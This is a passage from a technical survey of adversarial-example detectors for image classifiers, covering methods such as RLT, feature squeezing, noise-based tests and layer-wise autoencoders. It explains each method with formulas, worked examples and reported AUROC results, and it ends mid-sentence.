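- The total change in the rescaled activations, $\|\delta\|$, is at most $\varepsilon$.
- No coordinate changes by more than 3/16 of its original value.
- Both measures choose the correct class for the clean image.
- In at least one coordinate, the prototypes of the correct and wrong classes differ by more than a certain amount, which depends on $\varepsilon$.

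The argument relies on $\varepsilon$ limiting the L2 norm of the attacker's change. To flip the count's choice, the attacker must change some minimum number of coordinates substantially. To flip the KL choice, the change must also point far enough towards the wrong prototype. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the count requires four coordinates to change by 0.4 each, those changes contribute $4 \times 0.4^2 = 0.64$ to the squared norm, which can be at most 1. This leaves 0.36, so no other coordinate can change by more than 0.6. When the prototypes are far enough apart, the remaining change is too small to flip the KL choice.

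The guarantee has three limitations. First, $\varepsilon$ limits the change in the activations, and a small pixel budget doesn't ensure that this change is small or that each coordinate stays within 3/16 of its value. Second, in the proof outline, $\tau$ is chosen after the perturbation is given, whereas the working detector uses the same $\tau$ for every input. Third, the conditions refer to the clean image and its correct class, so a defender can't check them for a new input.

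#### Results

Li and Shoukry divided their test images by whether they met the conditions. The table shows the results for PGD with a budget of 2/255. The classifiers were a ResNet-18 and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An attack counts as stopped if KoALA flagged the image or still gave it the correct label.

| Classifier and dataset | Images that met the conditions | Attacks stopped, conditions met | Attacks stopped, conditions not met |
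|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3,345 of 5,000 | 100% | 42% |
| CLIP, Tiny-ImageNet | 510 of 5,000 | 100% | 84% |

KoALA made no errors on clean images that met the conditions, but this is because the conditions require both measures to label those images correctly. Among all clean images, it flagged or mislabelled 5% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, which gives the two measures many more ways to disagree about a clean image.

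The best results come from an extended version, KoALA⁺, which adds a third measure of similarity and coordinates that encode the class. Li and Shoukry report a recall of 0.97 for it on CIFAR-10, but this again includes attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly. In a separate test, it flagged 71% of images attacked with PGD, 74% with FGSM and 69% with Carlini–Wagner, all at 2/255. The basic version flagged between 64% and 66%.

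## How the disturbance grows from layer to layer

An attack begins as a pixel change too small to notice and ends as a different label, so the disturbance must grow somewhere in the layers between. Some detectors use where it grows, and by how much, as a feature. Kernel density, LID and the Mahalanobis distance instead describe where an image lies in activation space one layer at a time, without using the order of the layers.

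### Amplification

Take a clean image $x$ and an altered version $x'$. If $z_k(x)$ is the list of $D_k$ activations at layer $k$, the average squared change at that layer is

$$d_k = \frac{1}{D_k}\|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\|^2,$$

and the amplification from that layer to the next is

$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon_A}.$$

Averaging over $D_k$ makes layers of different sizes comparable. The constant $\varepsilon_A$, which Yun and colleagues set to 0.0001, keeps the ratio from becoming very large when layer $k$ hardly changes.

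Suppose the changes at five successive layers are 0.1, 0.12, 0.15, 3.0 and 3.3. The amplifications from each layer to the next are about 1.2, 1.25, 20 and 1.1, so the third step stands out. If every step had multiplied the change by 2.4 instead, the final change would be about the same size, but no step would look unusual. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun and colleagues hypothesize that attacks follow the first pattern, with sharp growth at a few layers and little elsewhere.

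In 2025 they supported this with errors measured by their own detector. Yun and colleagues' 2026 journal version tests amplification directly, on three datasets with four classifiers each. It sets each layer's bound at the mean amplification under harmless changes plus three standard deviations. As mentioned earlier, 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones exceeded the bound in at least one layer. The rate for attacked images was 99.9% with PGD, 94% with FGSM, 80% with AutoAttack and 76% with Carlini–Wagner.

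| Dataset | Attacked images above a bound | Step where amplification was most often largest |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | From the last hidden layer to the logits |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | Into the last convolutional block |
| ImageNet | 84% | Into the last convolutional block (ResNet) or from the pixels to the first block (VGG) |

Adversarial changes grow more than harmless ones partly because they start smaller. A random crop alters many pixels by far more than 8/255, so its effect is already large at the input and has less room to grow. Random noise is a closer comparison because it can be made the same size as the attack. In the earlier example based on Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, an attack moved the score about 55 times as far as noise of the same size. Amplification is calculated from squared changes, so the attack's amplification would be about 3,000 times that of the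 noise.

The evidence that the growth happens in only a few layers is weaker. On average, the step that amplified the disturbance most accounted for 70% of the total amplification in an attacked image, ranging from 51% to 90% across classifiers. The summary of the results gives no comparable figure for harmless changes. If one step in a network always amplifies more than the others, its share will be high even for images that haven't been attacked.

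Yun and colleagues call the pattern an empirical hypothesis that depends on the setting, not a universal property of attacks. The table supports this caution, since two kinds of classifier trained on the same ImageNet photographs usually had their largest amplification at opposite ends of the network.

### Recovery testing

A detector in use can't compute $A_k$, because it never has both $x$ and $x'$. Recovery testing (RT) replaces the missing clean image with a prediction. For each earlier layer, Yun and colleagues train a small network $R_k$ on clean images to rebuild that layer's activations from those of the last layer before the logits, $z_L$. Training needs no labels and no attacked images. For a new image, the error at layer $k$ is

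$$e_k(x) = \|z_k(x) - R_k(z_L(x))\|^2.$$

Suppose an attack barely changes a frog image's early activations but makes its last-layer activations resemble a lorry's. The recovery network has learned which early activations usually accompany a lorry, so it rebuilds lorry-like ones, which don't match the image's frog-like early activations.

Yun and colleagues prove that the error must rise if an attack moves the earlier layer's activations much further than their reconstruction. Suppose the rebuilt activations for the clean image are at most a distance of 1 from the real ones. If an attack moves the real activations by 5 and the rebuilt ones by only 2, the new distance is at least $5 - 2 - 1 = 2$. The same arithmetic works if the reconstruction moves by 5 and the layer by 2, as in the frog example. If both move by similar amounts, the theorem doesn't guarantee any increase.

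#### Scoring the errors

RT combines the errors of all $n$ rebuilt layers into one score, which depends on their average size and on how unevenly they are spread:

$$\mathrm{RT}(x) = \big(\log n - H(p)\big)\cdot\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k(x)\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{e_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{e_j(x)}}.$$

The formula for $p$ is the softmax function, which converts the errors into shares that sum to 1. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ measures how evenly the shares are spread. It equals $\log n$ when all the shares are equal and approaches 0 as one layer's share approaches 1.

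With four errors of (1, 1, 1, 1), each share is 0.25 and the entropy is $\log 4$, so the first factor is 0 and so is the score. With errors of (1, 1, 5, 1):

1. The shares are about 0.017, 0.017, 0.948 and 0.017.
2. Their entropy is 0.26, so the first factor is $1.39 - 0.26 = 1.12$.
3. The average error is 2, and its logarithm is 0.69.
4. The score is $1.12 \times 0.69 \approx 0.78$.

Errors of (5, 5, 5, 5) would also score 0, although every layer fits badly. Errors of (0, 0, 2, 0) are concentrated in one layer, but they score about −0.32 because the logarithm of their average, 0.5, is negative. A single large error can therefore raise or lower RT, depending on whether the average is above or below 1.

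A jump in amplification needn't produce one large error either. If the disturbance grows sharply between the third and fourth layers, the first three layers may all fit the last one badly. Yun and colleagues tested each factor by removing it from the score on CIFAR-10. Removing the entropy factor lowered the AUROC averaged over five attacks by only 0.010, while removing the size of the errors lowered it by 0.100. So RT works mainly because attacked images have larger errors, and the concentration of those errors adds little.

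### Logit-layer testing

RT can't check the logits, because there is no later layer to rebuild them from. In the amplification tests on CIFAR-10, the disturbance usually grew most in the step to the logits. Yun and colleagues cover this step with a second score, logit-layer testing (LT), which alters the image again and compares the change in the prediction with the change in the hidden layers.

They use up to six learned transformations of the image. For a transformation $g$ that turns $x$ into $x_g$, LT needs three quantities:

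- $\Delta z_g$, the squared change in the activations, averaged over the chosen layers.
- $\Delta\ell_g$, the squared distance between the class probabilities for $x_g$ and a list with 1 for the class originally predicted for $x$ and 0 for all others.
- $H$, the entropy of the class probabilities for $x$ before the transformation, which is high when the classifier is unsure.

The score is the average over all transformations of

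$$\log(H\cdot\Delta\ell_g + \varepsilon) - \log(\Delta z_g + \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. Training adjusts the transformations to make this score as low as possible on clean images. They come to change the hidden layers a good deal while leaving the prediction nearly alone.

Suppose there are two classes and a clean image has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, which become 0.98 and 0.02 after the transformation. Then $H$ is 0.056 and $\Delta\ell_g$ is 0.0008. For an attacked image near the border between the classes, the probabilities might go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7, which gives an $H$ of 0.50 and a $\Delta\ell_g$ of 0.98. If $\Delta z_g$ is 2 for both images, the clean one scores about −10.7 and the attacked one about −1.4. The attacked image's prediction changed far more for the same disturbance in the hidden layers.

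Across the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, 10% of the Carlini–Wagner images and 11% of the AutoAttack images had normal amplification at every layer but an LT above its upper bound. LT was most useful on the four ImageNet classifiers, where the share of such images, averaged over the two attacks, was between 19% and 29%. Across all 12 combinations, another 14% of the Carlini–Wagner images and 9% of the AutoAttack images exceeded neither kind of bound.

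### RLT

The combined score, recovery and logit testing (RLT), puts RT and LT on the same scale before adding them. Let $F_{RT}$ and $F_{LT}$ give the share of clean images that score below a given value, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

$$\mathrm{RLT}(x) = \big[\Phi^{-1}(F_{RT}(\mathrm{RT}(x)))\big]^2 + \big[\Phi^{-1}(F_{LT}(\mathrm{LT}(x)))\big]^2.$$

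An image has a position of 2 if its RT is higher than that of 97.7% of clean images, and −2 if its RT is higher than that of only 2.3%. Either position adds 4 to RLT, so RLT flags unusually low values of RT as well as unusually high ones. The detector sets its threshold using only clean images, for which RLT averages 2.

Flagging low values makes sense for RT because a concentrated error can lower it. It may matter even more for LT, because an attack can leave the classifier very confident in the wrong class, which makes the entropy $H$ tiny and LT low. Consistent with this, LT never exceeded its upper bound for PGD images in the 12 combinations, yet it separated PGD images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.986 in a separate test on CIFAR-10. When Yun and colleagues removed the entropy from LT, the AUROC fell to 0.594. The 12 combinations and the CIFAR-10 test used different classifiers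 and budgets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Squaring the scores makes it harder to detect an attack that only raises them, because low scores then count as suspicious too. For a single normally distributed score, an FPR of 5% requires a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations if only high values count and 1.96 if low values count too. Some attacks will fall between these thresholds, and squaring will miss them. Squaring may also cause false alarms on very ordinary clean images, which have unusually small errors and very stable predictions.

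### Results on standard attacks

The main tests used ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, on ImageNet. The budget was 0.05 for FGSM (almost 13/255), 0.02 for PGD (about 5/255) and 8/255 for the other attacks. The table gives the AUROC, and a dash means the comparison did not include the attack.

| Dataset and score | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | Square |
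|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RT | 0.9993 | 0.9689 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.8538 |
| CIFAR-10, LT | 0.9750 | 0.9861 | 0.9708 | 0.9960 | 0.9747 |
| CIFAR-10, RLT | 0.9985 | 0.9937 | 0.9991 | 0.9999 | 0.9595 |
| ImageNet, RT | 0.9431 | 0.9999 | 0.9218 | – | – |
| ImageNet, LT | 0.9618 | 0.9789 | 0.9406 | – | – |
| ImageNet, RLT | 0.9760 | 0.9999 | 0.9119 | – | – |

RLT was weakest against Square on CIFAR-10 and Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet. In both cases LT alone did better, as did BEYOND, a rival detector that relies on a large separate network. A weak RT score makes the combination worse because it still adds random variation. If the two scores are independent on clean images, the threshold for an FPR of 5% is 3.84 for one squared score and 5.99 for the sum of two. An attack that moves LT to 2.2 gives a squared score of 4.84, which is above the threshold for LT alone, but RT must add another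 1.15 to reach the threshold for RLT.

For Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet, RLT scored lower than either of its parts, although both carried useful information. If the scores for clean and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width, RLT's AUROC of 0.912 corresponds to a TPR of about 61% at an FPR of 5%, so it would miss about four in ten of these attacks.

The weakness against Square may come partly from the size of the recovery networks. Reducing their depth from five layers to two raised RT's AUROC against Square by 0.110 and lowered it against PGD by 0.020. A defender with only clean images could not tell which depth works better or which layer each score should start from. Starting RT and LT at the same layer lowered RLT's average AUROC by about 0.01 compared with the best separate choices.

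#### Rates at a fixed threshold

Yun and colleagues also report RLT's detection rates on CIFAR-10 at chosen FPRs, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack. At an FPR of 5%, RLT detected 99% of PGD examples, 90% of Carlini–Wagner examples, 89% of AutoAttack examples and 85% of FGSM examples. The FGSM rate is lower than expected from the AUROC in the table, but that AUROC was measured with a larger budget.

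The main table gives RLT an AUROC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack. In another test with the same attack, classifier and budget, RLT still missed 6% of the attacked images at an FPR of 50%. Together with the TPRs at lower FPRs, that limits the AUROC to at most 0.962, so the two results can't come from the same detector and images. Yun and colleagues may have trained the detector differently or changed the attack settings in one of the tests, but 89% is the safer figure for someone choosing a threshold.

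The Carlini–Wagner results also depend on an unusually weak attack. After 50 steps at a budget of 8/255, the undefended classifier still labelled 47% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 92% of clean ones. PGD and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%. An attack that often fails may leave different traces from one that searches longer for the smallest change that works.

#### Other classifiers

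On CIFAR-100, RLT's AUROC averaged at least 0.97 over three attacks for each of four small convolutional networks. Detection was weaker on a vision transformer, where the AUROC against PGD with a budget of 0.03 was 0.907 on CIFAR-10 and 0.845 on CIFAR-100.

Yun and colleagues tested no other transformer, and they had to group this one's activations into chunks before the recovery networks could use them. They don't claim that the method works for networks trained substantially differently, such as those that learn from unlabelled images. The other limit they state is that attackers who know about RLT can evade it much more often when it is used alone.

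### Computing cost

With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, RLT needs 0.49 billion arithmetic operations per image and has 2.59 million parameters, far fewer than BEYOND's 20.6 million but about 1.5 times as many as the classifier. LT also has to run the classifier again for every transformation, but one transformation worked about as well as four, with a difference in average AUROC of only 0.0001.

Smaller recovery networks often do nearly as well. On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues reduced the detector for ResNet-110 from 5.2 million parameters to about 74,000, or 4% of the classifier's size, and the AUROC against PGD fell only from 0.998 to 0.996. Shrinking the detector for MobileNet, a network designed for phones, lowered the AUROC more. It was 0.974 when the detector had 1.9 times as many parameters as MobileNet, 0.951 at a quarter of MobileNet's size, and 0.877 at 7%.

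### Paths through activation space

Following an image from layer to layer is an older idea than amplification. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, Katzir and Elovici (2018) recorded which class an image most resembled at each layer. They reasoned that an attacked image of a frog still resembles a frog in the early layers but resembles, say, a lorry in the last ones. DKNN also looks up neighbours at several layers but pools them, whereas Katzir and Elovici used the order in which the classes appear.

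Katzir and Elovici's method reduces each layer's activations to at most 100 principal components, then assigns the image the majority class of its five nearest clean neighbours at that layer. A clean image may also switch class between layers, mostly early in the network, where the classes still overlap. The method estimates how often clean images switch at each step and uses these rates to calculate the likelihood of a new image's whole sequence of classes.

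Suppose 40%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 1% of clean images switch at five successive steps. An image that switches only at the first step has a log-likelihood of

$$\log 0.4 + \log 0.7 + \log 0.9 + \log 0.95 + \log 0.99 \approx -1.4.$$

An image that switches only at the last step has a log-likelihood of about −5.6. Both images switch once, but the late switch is much rarer among clean images. The calculation treats the steps as independent, which they probably aren't, since an image that has just switched may lie between two classes and soon switch back.

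Katzir and Elovici tested only the Carlini–Wagner attack, which fooled the classifier on every image. The AUROC was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, attacked images switched more often than clean ones through most of the network, not only near the end. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis of a few large shifts, because a small movement can change the nearest neighbours of an image that lies between two classes.

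Many of the false alarms came from images that the classifier got wrong without an attack. It misclassified 6.3% of images overall, but 30% to 40% of those that the detector wrongly flagged. When Katzir and Elovici excluded the misclassified images, the AUROC rose to 0.95. A user might welcome an alarm on a misclassified image, but the alarm isn't evidence of an attack.

### Layer-wise autoencoders

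RT's use of reconstruction errors also has a precedent. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020), Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues attached an autoencoder to each of several layers of a classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list. When trained on one layer's activations for clean images, it learns to rebuild the combinations of activations they produce, and rebuilds unfamiliar combinations less accurately.

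Each autoencoder gives two features. The reconstruction error measures how far the activations lie from the region that clean images occupy, and the norm of the compressed activations measures how far out they lie within that region. Wójcik and colleagues found that larger perturbations mainly raised the reconstruction error, which was also the more useful feature for detection.

They explain the growth differently from Yun and colleagues. If every layer can enlarge a change somewhat, the enlargements multiply, so a tiny change in the pixels may become large after many layers without a sharp jump at any of them. Eight layers that each double the change would enlarge it 256 times. In their experiments, FGSM examples already stood out in early layers, but DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and PGD examples stayed close to clean ones until the last layers. They examined only a few layers, so their results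 can't show whether the growth between those layers was gradual or sudden.

An autoencoder rebuilds a layer from a compressed copy of the same layer, while RT rebuilds it from the last layer. RT can therefore detect an image whose early activations are typical of a frog but whose last-layer activations are typical of a lorry. Separate autoencoders might miss this image because the activations at each layer are normal on their own.

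Wójcik and colleagues tested ResNet and DenseNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They counted clean images with added noise as non-adversarial, so the detector couldn't succeed by flagging every noisy image. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six combinations of classifier and dataset.

| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.784 to 0.989 |
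| BIM | 0.991 to 1.000 | 0.802 to 0.975 |
| PGD | 0.966 to 0.996 | 0.710 to 0.942 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.950 to 0.978 | 0.623 to 0.900 |
| DeepFool | 0.780 to 0.973 | 0.619 to 0.894 |

The detectors trained on attacks used the full compressed lists, while the others used only the two features per layer. This difference explains little of the gap, because restricting the attack-trained detectors to the same two features lowered their average AUROC by only about 0.01. Most of the gap came from the other detectors having no attacked images to learn from.

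On CIFAR-10, the autoencoders trained only on clean images reached AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.74 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, while RT, which also trains only on clean images, reached 0.9999. RT may do better partly because it compares layers with each other. But the attack on RT's classifier was the weak 50-step version, so a fair comparison would need to test both detectors against the same, stronger attack.

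## How the model reacts when the input is changed again

Logit-layer testing alters an image and compares how much the prediction changes with how much the hidden layers change. Many other detectors use only the prediction. They change the input again and compare the classifier's outputs before and after that change.

Changing the input again can reveal an adversarial example because the attacked image and its clean original lie on opposite sides of a border between two classes. The attacked image is therefore no further from the border than the length of the perturbation. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image just past the border, where a second small change may push it back. Most clean images should keep their labels after the same change.

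Even when an input is near a border, the second change has to point towards that border to flip the label. In the earlier linear example, an attack with a budget of 8/255 moves the score by 9.6, while random noise of the same size typically moves it by 0.17. Suppose positive scores mean frog, negative scores mean lorry, and a clean frog scores 4. If an attack stops at −0.1, noise restores the old label about 28% of the time, and at least one of eight noisy copies does so about 93% of the time. An attack that uses its whole budget reaches −5.6, and noise almost never undoes it. Such high-confidence examples are the main difficulty for this family of features.

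### Simplifying the image

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, removed detail that a classifier shouldn't need and checked whether the prediction survived. They used three ways of simplifying an image, which they call squeezers:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as 2 by 2 pixels.
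- Non-local means looks for similar patches in a wider area and replaces each patch with their average.

Each squeezer suits a different kind of perturbation. With 3 bits per colour there are eight levels, and pixel values of 120 and 124 both become 109, so a change of 4 disappears. But 126 becomes 109 and 130 becomes 146, so a change of 4 across a rounding border grows to about 36. Rounding does little against $L_0$ attacks, which change a few pixels heavily. Median smoothing removes such changes better, because a single white pixel in a black patch never becomes the median.

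If $g(x)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities, the score for one squeezer is

$$s(x) = \|g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}})\|_1,$$

the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. The table shows three made-up images, with the probabilities of frog, lorry and ship.

| Image | Before squeezing | After squeezing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.86, 0.10, 0.04 | 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08 |
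| Attacked frog | 0.05, 0.92, 0.03 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.70 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 1.44 |
| Attacked frog, low confidence | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.40 |

The score reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier moves all its probability from one class to another. In the last row, the label changes from lorry to frog, but the score is fairly low because the classifier had low confidence both times.

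A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can use several squeezers and keep the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold on clean images, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 5%. The threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST, where squeezing hardly affects clean images, but 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet. So squeezing moved more than half of the total probability to other classes for about one clean image in twenty on the colour datasets.

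#### Detection rates

Xu and colleagues tested up to eleven attacks, with 100 images for each. The best combination of squeezers detected 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4%, 5% and 8%. These results are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the combination that detected the attacks best. On CIFAR-10, a single squeezer, 2-by-2 median smoothing, detected 84%.

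The averages hide large differences between attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21% | 43% |
| BIM | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool | 77% | 79% |
| Carlini–Wagner, six versions | 98% to 100% | 92% to 100% |
| JSMA, two versions | 84% to 89% | – |

This is nearly the reverse of the results for pixel statistics, which detected FGSM easily and often missed Carlini–Wagner. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM escape detection because their perturbations are larger. That fits FGSM, whose perturbations on CIFAR-10 were about three times as long as those of the $L_2$ version of Carlini–Wagner, but not BIM, whose perturbations were smaller than those of the $L_\infty$ version in both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norm.

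Whether an attack aims at a particular class may matter more. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool accept any wrong class, while all the other attacks aimed at either the next class in the list or the one the classifier considered least likely. An attack that accepts any class may change the label to a similar one, such as from cat to dog, and the classifier may still label the image a dog after squeezing. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool had the lowest detection rates on both colour datasets, averaging 51% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on ImageNet. Most of the tested attacks aimed at a particular class, so the overall rates of 85% and 86% depend heavily on the mix of attacks.

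### Adding noise

A detector can add random noise to the input instead of squeezing it. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier detectors that do this. Hu and colleagues measured how much the noise changes the class probabilities. Roth and colleagues used the logits instead and called this a test of log-odds.

Let $Z_k(x)$ be the logit of class $k$, let $y$ be the predicted class and let $\eta$ be the noise. For every other class $z$, the test measures

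$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[Z_z(x+\eta) - Z_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[Z_z(x) - Z_y(x)\big].$$

The difference between two classes' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which gives the test its name. Suppose an attacked image of a frog has logits of 9 for lorry, 7 for frog and 1 for ship, and noise changes them to 7, 8 and 1. Relative to lorry, frog has gained 3 and ship has gained 2. If such gains are unusual for clean images of lorries, the image is suspicious, and the largest gain suggests that its original class was frog.

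Logits keep information that is lost in the probabilities. If noise changes two logits from 12 and 2 to 8 and 2, the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 6, but the probability of the leading class falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975.

One noisy copy gives an unreliable answer, because the noise may point in a harmless direction. Averaging over $n$ independent copies divides the random part of the result by $\sqrt{n}$. According to Bhusal and colleagues, Roth and colleagues' test needs more than 2,000 noisy copies per image, which is too slow when predictions must be quick. Averaging over that many copies would divide the random part by about 45.

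#### A noise detector for medical images

A cheaper version may be enough when there are only two classes. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) tested one on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. Their classifiers give one number between 0 (healthy) and 1 (diseased). The detector works as follows:

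1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and record how much the output changes.
2. Repeat this eight times and take the median change, so that one unlucky draw has little effect.
3. Flag the image if the change exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes measured on clean images.

If the changes in the model's output on clean images have a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.10. If the output for an attacked X-ray falls from 0.62 to 0.18, it has changed by 0.44, so the detector flags the X-ray.

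Across three datasets, three classifiers and four attacks, the detector caught an average of 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The detection rate was lowest for FGSM on retinal photographs (81.7%) and highest for DeepFool on brain scans (99.8%).

Several choices made detection easier. The iterative attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, so the images lay just past the border, where noise is most likely to undo an attack. The researchers discarded attacks that failed. They picked the noise level that gave the best results for each classifier and dataset, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that DeepFool needed only 0.01. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't tune the noise this way.

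A separate test on chest X-rays included failed attacks and images that the classifier had misclassified before any attack. With a threshold chosen by hand, the detector flagged 86.1% of the attacked images and 3.0% of the clean ones. It flagged 98.0% of the attacked images when the test was limited to the 429 of 624 images whose clean versions the classifier had scored within 0.2 of the correct label. A hospital that receives an attacked scan could not make this selection, because it has neither the clean image nor its correct label.

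Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that noise destroys the perturbation while leaving the image mostly intact. They report that noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 caused a mean squared error of 0.001 in a clean image and 0.225 in an FGSM perturbation. But adding the same noise to both should cause the same error, about 0.0009, so the larger figure must come from rescaling the perturbation. Adding noise also doesn't remove the perturbation. The results show that noise often reverses the prediction, but not why.

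They also observe that attacked images nearly always return to their original class when noise is added. With only two classes, any change of label returns an attacked image to its original class, so the result would be more informative with ten classes or a thousand. They leave that test to future work.

### When attacked images react less than clean ones

So far, a large reaction has been the sign of an attack, but stronger attacks can produce inputs that cause a smaller reaction than clean ones. Bhusal and colleagues ran feature squeezing on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.84 against Carlini–Wagner, but only 0.25 against PGD at 8/255 and 0.13 at 32/255.

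Squeezing's AUROC of 0.13 on PGD images is far from the 0.5 of random guessing. The PGD images had gone so far into the wrong class that squeezing changed the model's output less for them than for clean images. A detector that flagged small changes instead of large ones would have an AUROC of 0.87 on PGD images but only 0.16 on Carlini–Wagner images.

Bhusal and colleagues saw the same reversal with noise, which changed the logits of attacked images more than those of clean ones on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They suggest that clean colour photographs tend to lie close to the boundaries between classes, while attacked ones lie outside the region that the training images cover, where the classifier responds little to further noise.

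The noise levels also differed, which makes the datasets hard to compare. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005 of the pixel range on MNIST and 0.15 on CIFAR-10, or about 1 and 38 on the 0–255 scale. Noise as strong as that on CIFAR-10 obscures much of a clean photograph, so the logits would probably change a lot wherever the photograph lies in input space. Measuring both datasets over the same range of noise would show how much of the reversal comes from the images.

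A detector could cover both kinds of attack by flagging both unusually small and unusually large changes, as RLT does with its squared scores.

### Attacking again

Another way to find images that lie too deep in a class is to attack them again and count the steps needed to push them into another class. Hu and colleagues chose that other class at random and combined the step count with their noise test.

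In the linear example, each step of 1/255 moves the score by 1.2. An attacked frog at −0.1 needs one step to cross back over zero, and one at −5.6 needs five. The clean frog with a score of 4 needs four steps to cross zero, so an unusually low count suggests an attack that stopped early, and an unusually high count one that continued well past zero. But clean images vary too, and a clean frog with a score of 7 needs six steps, more than either attacked image.

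The noise test and the step count can each catch adversarial examples that the other misses. An attacker who stops at the decision boundary risks failing the noise test, and one who goes further past it to pass that test increases the step count. But computing the step count requires the classifier's gradients, and the result depends on the step size and the target class. Bhusal and colleagues left the step count out of their comparison, so their results for Hu and colleagues' detector apply only to the noise test.

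#### The direction of the gradient

A detector can use the direction of the gradient calculated at the start of a new attack as a feature, without running the rest of the attack. This direction gives the combination of pixel changes that would most quickly weaken the current prediction. If an earlier attack has made the model classify a picture of a frog as a lorry, the direction may point back towards the frog class, whereas for a clean picture of a lorry it should depend more on the parts that make the picture look like a lorry.

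The defender can compare the gradient $u$ of a new image with the average gradient $v$ of clean images in the same predicted class, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the average gradient is (2, 2, −1). An image with gradient (3, 1, −2) has a similarity of 0.89 to the average, and one with gradient (1, −2, 2) has a similarity of −0.44. The second image would be suspicious if clean images rarely scored that low.

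Real gradients have thousands of entries, and those for two clean images of lorries in different positions may be almost unrelated, so an average gradient can be a poor reference. Bhusal and colleagues review a detector that feeds gradients to a trained classifier instead of comparing them with an average. The classifier has to be trained on attacked images, and an attacker can try to fool it too.

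### Masking one part at a time

Gradients predict the effect of an extremely small change to a pixel. A detector can also directly measure the effect of removing part of the image. The leave-one-out method masks one pixel or region, runs the classifier again and records how far the score of the predicted class falls. This drop is the part's attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributed to the prediction. The method then restores that part and masks the next one.

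ML-LOO, a detector described by Bhusal and colleagues, measures how widely the drops in a model's score are spread when different parts of the input are masked. One measure of spread is the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose that masking each of five regions of a clean image lowers the score by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30. The quartiles are 0.02 and 0.03, so the IQR is 0.01. If the drops for an attacked image are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50, the quartiles are 0.10 and 0.35, and the IQR is 0.25.

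In the clean image, the region that might contain the frog's head has a score of 0.30, but this high score doesn't affect the IQR. The IQR is large only when many regions have quite different scores. This fits Bhusal and colleagues' observation that positive scores are spread over more pixels in attacked images than in clean ones.

The full ML-LOO also calculates attributions for hidden layers and trains a separate detector for each attack. Bhusal and colleagues tested a reduced version that wasn't trained on attacks, left out hidden layers, and calculated attributions from gradients instead of by masking. Its AUROC averaged 0.90 on MNIST, 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and less than 0.5 on ImageNet. These results suggest that the IQR of pixel attributions isn't enough to detect adversarial examples in colour photographs, but they don't measure the performance of the full detector,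 which was re-tested later. Text detectors use the same procedure with words instead of pixels.

### PASA

PASA combines the sensitivity of the prediction to noise with the sensitivity of the attribution scores. For the scores it uses Integrated Gradients (IG), which adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $u$, such as a black image, to the image $x$. If $F$ is the classifier's output for the predicted class, the score of pixel $i$ is

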